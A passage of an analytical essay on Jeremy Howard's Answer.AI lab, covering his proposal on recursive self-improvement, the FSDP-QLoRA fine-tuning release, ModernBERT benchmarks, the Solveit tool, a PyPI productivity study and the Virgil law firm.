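Howard raised the concentration of power again during the Fable 5 dispute. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, he proposed an "easy solution" for anyone who wants to slow recursive self-improvement, where AI helps build better AI. The lab with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, and everyone else should have access to it. "By definition", he wrote, the frontier would then stop advancing. Anthropic had done the reverse by using its best model for its own research while hindering others.

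The proposal would stop the leader from pulling further ahead, but it would not stop frontier models from improving, because the second-placed lab could use the best model to build a better one. Howard does not want a slowdown, and said in the same thread that self-improvement should be opened up and democratised as much as possible. His criticism of Anthropic is stronger than his proposal, since a company that thinks this research is dangerous enough to restrict needs to explain why its own work is safe.

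In the interview with Scarfe, Howard said his side had "probably won" the 2023 debate about extinction, and that he had never needed to predict how powerful AI would become. He argued that even if it became incredibly powerful, handing it to one company or government would be the worst response. Scarfe raised the worry that attackers may gain more from AI than defenders do, but moved on before Howard could answer.

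Howard's biggest worry about current AI is that people will "enfeeble" themselves by letting it do work that would have made them more competent. Answer.AI does not need a frontier model to work on that problem, because much depends on how the tools around a model are designed.

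## What the lab built, and what that shows

Howard's launch post promised research on fine-tuning and on wider use of AI, but it didn't say the lab would give the results away. The lab still made its first release open source and usually did the same afterwards. It explained in March 2024 that it was a public benefit company with a charter to produce long-term benefit from AI, so free software and public research suited its mission.

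### Fine-tuning a large model on gaming cards

That first release, on 6 March 2024, let people fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on a desktop computer with two gaming graphics cards. Answer.AI built it with Tim Dettmers of the University of Washington and two engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. According to *You can now train a 70b language model at home* (2024), a machine with data-centre cards cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a desktop with two gaming cards cost under $10,000. The gaming cards were nearly as fast, but each had only 24 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on the best data-centre cards.

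A parameter normally takes up 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so 70 billion of them need 140 GB. Training needs more memory on top of that for its intermediate results. Answer.AI combined three existing techniques to make everything fit:

1. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the model shrinks to 35 GB. But a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, and training works by nudging parameters a tiny amount at a time, so a quantized model can run but cannot learn in the usual way.
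2. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the model alone and trains small added matrices, called adapters, which are generally less than 1% of its size. The adapters are not quantized, so they can learn. Dettmers had already combined the two techniques as QLoRA, and his team had used it to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB card.
3. Fully sharded data parallel (FSDP), a library from Meta, splits the model across several cards. For each layer, a card copies in the pieces it lacks, does its calculation and deletes them again. A simpler method puts the first layers on one card and the later layers on the next, but then only one card works at a time.

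The 35 GB model is too big for one gaming card. Splitting it across two puts 17.5 GB on each card and leaves about 6.5 GB per card for the rest of the training. The software can also move parameters to the computer's ordinary memory when the cards don't need them.

Much of the work was getting QLoRA and FSDP to run together. FSDP could only split floating-point numbers, but quantized models usually stored their parameters as integers. Benjamin Warner at Answer.AI and Titus von Koeller at Hugging Face independently thought of packing the 4-bit values into a format that FSDP could split. Warner also found a bug that quantized the parameters again each time they were moved back from CPU memory, which in effect turned the model into random numbers.

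Answer.AI argued that nobody else had a good reason to do this, because academics get little credit for combining existing tools, big companies already owned the expensive cards, and start-ups struggle to justify free software to their investors. This is plausible and fits Howard's view that the big labs overlook useful small problems. But Dettmers was an academic, FSDP came from a big company, and Hugging Face staff worked on the project. Other organisations had neglected only the last step of joining their work together.

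The word "train" in the title also slightly overstates what the release does. Willison (2024), in a link post with the same title, pointed out that the release was about fine-tuning an existing model, not necessarily training one from scratch. Users still need a company such as Meta to publish the model they start from.

Other developers soon built the method into their own tools. Hugging Face's *FSDP-QLoRA*, a guide in a standard quantization library's documentation, still taught it in July 2026 and credited Answer.AI. Newer software makes the same kind of work easier. Red Hat's *Unsloth and Training Hub* (2026) offers QLoRA through the Unsloth package, which can also use several cards. NVIDIA says Unsloth can fine-tune models of up to 40 billion parameters on one of its newer cards, and it ran its tests on a 32 GB gaming card. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 35 GB at 4 bits, so people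 with 32 GB cards still have reason to split it across several.

### ModernBERT

In December 2024, Answer.AI and another AI company, LightOn, released ModernBERT, a successor to BERT. Clavié had started the project without asking permission. BERT, which dates from 2018, is an encoder, a model that turns a passage into a list of numbers that other software can use to categorize the passage or find similar ones. It processes text in both directions, while a chatbot's model generates text using only the words so far.

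Encoders are small, which makes them cheap to run on large amounts of text. *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that filtered 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text by quality. The job cost about $60,000 at commercial rates with a BERT-based model. Even with Google's Gemini Flash, a low-priced chatbot model, it would have cost more than $1 million.

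*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin et al., 2024) describes how the team applied several years of progress on chatbot models to an encoder, ModernBERT. It accepts up to 8,192 tokens at once, compared with 512 for BERT. Long texts are normally slow to process because the model compares every token with every other. ModernBERT does this only in every third layer, and in the others it compares each token only with its neighbours in a 128-token window. Older encoders also padded short texts with blank tokens to make all texts the same length, and ModernBERT removes this padding. The team chose the layer sizes to suit common graphics cards, including gaming ones.

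They trained it on 2 trillion tokens, mostly English text and code, by hiding 30% of the tokens and having the model predict them. They built the model from scratch, although Answer.AI's staff believe that researchers build too many models that way. It was small, with 149 million parameters in the base version and 395 million in the large. LightOn sponsored the computing.

The base version did well against older encoders of similar size (higher scores are better):

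| Test | BERT | DeBERTaV3 | GTE-en-MLM | ModernBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language understanding (GLUE) | 84.7 | 88.1 | 85.6 | 88.4 |
| Search, one vector per document (BEIR) | 38.9 | 20.2 | 41.4 | 41.6 |
| Long documents, one vector each, no extra training | 23.9 | 5.4 | 34.3 | 27.4 |
| Long documents, one vector per token | 28.1 | 21.9 | 69.3 | 80.2 |
| Finding the description that matches a piece of code | 41.2 | 17.5 | 44.9 | 56.4 |

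ModernBERT does well at nearly everything, while DeBERTaV3 almost equals it on language understanding but is poor at search. ModernBERT's leads on the first two tests are tiny, though, and GTE-en-MLM is clearly better at searching long documents when each is represented by a single vector, unless both models get extra training on that task. The large version of ModernBERT also scores a point below DeBERTaV3 on language understanding.

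ModernBERT was slower than BERT on texts of exactly 512 tokens when Warner and colleagues tested both on a gaming card, although their launch post called it an improvement in both speed and accuracy, with no trade-offs. BERT processed about 180,000 tokens a second in that test and ModernBERT about 148,000. With texts of mixed length, which are more common in practice, BERT fell to 90,000 and ModernBERT hardly slowed down.

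ModernBERT's developers expected it to become the new standard, but most users have stayed with BERT. Hugging Face showed 4.7 million monthly downloads for ModernBERT base in September 2026. The original BERT base model had about twenty times as many in July, at 97 million, up from 68 million when ModernBERT came out. Many of those downloads probably come from old systems that work well enough that nobody wants to rebuild and retest them.

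Researchers have adopted ModernBERT more readily. The original handles only English, so other teams have made versions for more languages. *moBERTo* (2026) continued ModernBERT's training in Portuguese, and mmBERT extended the design to more than 1,800 languages. *MoganBERT-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish encoder, calls the architecture the "de facto basis for language-specific adaptations".

Warner and colleagues had also suggested combining their training method with DeBERTaV3's, in which a model learns to spot words another model has swapped. In November, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues did this in *ModernELECTRA* (2026). Their English model has about a fifth as many parameters as ModernBERT's base version and scores 86.0 on the GLUE benchmark.

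Encoders still seem worth building. *NeoMME* (2026) describes Ettin, an experiment that compared encoders and chatbot-style models of the same shape, trained on the same data. The encoders were better at sorting and searching text but worse at writing it. But developers can now convert a chatbot-style model into an encoder, which gives ModernBERT a new kind of competitor.

### Solveit

Answer.AI also made tools for programmers. FastHTML, from August 2024, lets them write an interactive web application entirely in Python, in as few as six lines. A month later Howard proposed llms.txt, a file that website owners can add to give language models a short description of the site and links to more detail.

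The lab built Solveit to address Howard's worry that people let AI do work they would have learned from. Whitaker (2025), in *Launching Solveit, the antidote to AI fatigue*, based the method on the mathematician George Polya's 1945 book *How to Solve It*. Polya advised readers to understand the problem, make a plan, check each step while carrying it out, and then review what they had learned.

Whitaker demonstrated this on a puzzle from Advent of Code, a yearly set of programming problems. The puzzle gives two columns of numbers and involves comparing them in sorted order. He took one small part of it, which was to extract the first column and sort it, and worked on a sample of six lines:

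1. Split the text into lines and print them. The first line is "3 4", the second "4 3", and so on.
2. Take the first number from each line and print the result: 3, 4, 2, 1, 3, 3.
3. Sort the numbers and print them again: 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4.
4. Put the working pieces together in one function and run it to confirm that it gives the same answer.

Each step takes at most a few lines of code, so mistakes show up almost immediately. A programmer who gets stuck can ask the AI about just that step. Whitaker admitted that one line of code could do the whole job, and said people can take bigger steps as they improve.

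Solveit keeps the user's notes, code and questions to the AI in one document, which the AI can see in full. *A Guide to Solveit Features* (Turgutlu, 2025) describes several features that keep the user doing the work. Code from the AI does not run until the user moves it into place. After each answer, the next box is for the user's own code by default. In Learning mode, the AI asks what the user already knows and breaks its explanations into parts. Another mode gives "default Claude behavior", so Solveit relies at least partly on Anthropic and is exposed to changes in Anthropic's prices and terms.

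The lab's other main idea is dialog engineering, which means editing a conversation with an AI to keep it useful. In an ordinary chatbot, a wrong answer and the argument about it stay in the conversation, and the model reads them again each time it replies. Whitaker argues that a model that sees errors in a conversation will predict more errors, because language models mostly learn by predicting the next word in existing documents, where mistakes tend to come with more mistakes. He concluded that every correction makes bad answers more likely.

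Solveit users can rewrite or delete the AI's answers. They can also hide a failed attempt, so that it stays on the page but isn't sent to the AI. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Solveit leaves out the oldest messages first, but users can pin messages to keep them included.

Whitaker's explanation is reasonable, but he gave no measurements for it, and he probably overstates it by saying "every" correction. A correction also gives the model information about what went wrong, which may help more than the visible error hurts. Editing is also useful only if the user notices the mistake, which a beginner often won't.

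The evidence that Solveit works comes mainly from satisfied users. About 1,000 people took the trial course that began in late 2024, and Whitaker wrote that hundreds of them said it had changed their lives. In *The AI platform I use every day*, Ries quoted one with 25 years' experience who said it "makes me better as a programmer". But these people chose to take the course, and by Ries's account many were already successful in AI. Their praise cannot show whether they learned or produced more than they would have with another tool. Finding out would require randomly assigning similar programmers to Solveit or a rival and testing them afterwards.

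Answer.AI's own use of Solveit is better evidence that it can handle serious work. Whitaker wrote that the staff do most of their daily work in it, and they used it to build and run the servers that host it.

### The study of Python packages

The lab has also looked for signs that the usual way of programming with AI produces more software. In *So where are all the AI apps?*, Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026) counted packages on PyPI, the main public store of reusable Python code. They reasoned that if AI had made programmers even twice as productive, the extra output should show up there. Howard based his March 2026 remark about a "tiny uptick" on this study.

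They first counted new packages each month and found no clear change after ChatGPT came out, apart from floods of spam and malware. Because anyone can upload a trivial package, they then took the 15,000 packages most downloaded in December 2025 and counted how often their makers released updates. Packages that first appeared in 2014 typically had 6 releases in their first year, those from 2019 had 10, and those from after ChatGPT's release had 13. The rise began too early for AI to explain all of it.

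The exception was software about AI. Among the more popular half of the sample, recent AI packages had 21 to 26 releases in their first year, while other packages stayed at about 10. Gallagher and Dimmendaal suggested that people who build AI tools may be better at using them, or that investors' money may be paying for more work on AI. They could not tell from their data which mattered more. The second explanation would mean that AI had not made these programmers faster.

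In April, Gallagher and Dimmendaal added that programmers had created more than 25,000 new packages in March 2026, nearly twice as many as in March 2025. They did not explain the jump and wanted to see whether it would last. Some of it could be spam, as in earlier spikes, but it weakens their first finding. Their figures on package updates cannot resolve this, because the sample dates from December, before the jump.

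PyPI also leaves out most new phone apps, websites, companies' internal tools and small programs that people write for themselves, because it holds components that programmers share. AI might even reduce the number of packages, since a programmer can now ask a model for a few functions instead of looking for a package that contains them. Gallagher and Dimmendaal limited their conclusion to PyPI, but their finding is still good evidence against claims that programmers in general had become ten times as productive by the end of 2025.

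The study does not show that Solveit is any better. Whitaker argues that people who let AI write everything end up with code they don't understand, and a count of packages cannot measure whether people understand their code.

### Virgil

Howard has tried a similar approach in law. In 2024 he set up Virgil, a law firm for start-ups with three lawyers, according to Capital Brief's *Jeremy Howard's new AI law firm Virgil*. He thought lawyers would gain little from buying ready-made software. At Virgil, he said, "our AI researchers" talked to the lawyers every day, built something with them, tried it the next day and reworked it.

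The legal project is closer to General Electric's laboratory than most of what Answer.AI does, because its researchers get their problems from colleagues who have to use the results. In the week of the launch, Howard predicted that the project would make legal work ten times as efficient.

Ries is also involved in Virgil. In a 2026 question-and-answer session on the forum Hacker News, *I'm Eric Ries, author of "The Lean Startup" and new book "Incorruptible"*, he wrote that he had helped to start it because most law firms made it too hard for young companies to protect their mission. Virgil now specialises in that work, and also handles payroll, compliance and some finance for a flat subscription fee. Its lawyers use AI but do not leave the legal work to it, a principle much like Solveit's.

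Virgil's formal tie to Answer.AI is less clear. Answer.AI has backed a legal venture with both founders on its team, which was probably Virgil or a forerunner. Howard's remark about "our AI researchers" also suggests that the lab's staff worked with the firm. But Ries did not mention Answer.AI when he described Virgil, and neither he nor Howard said who owns Virgil, so its subscription fees may not fund any of the lab's research.
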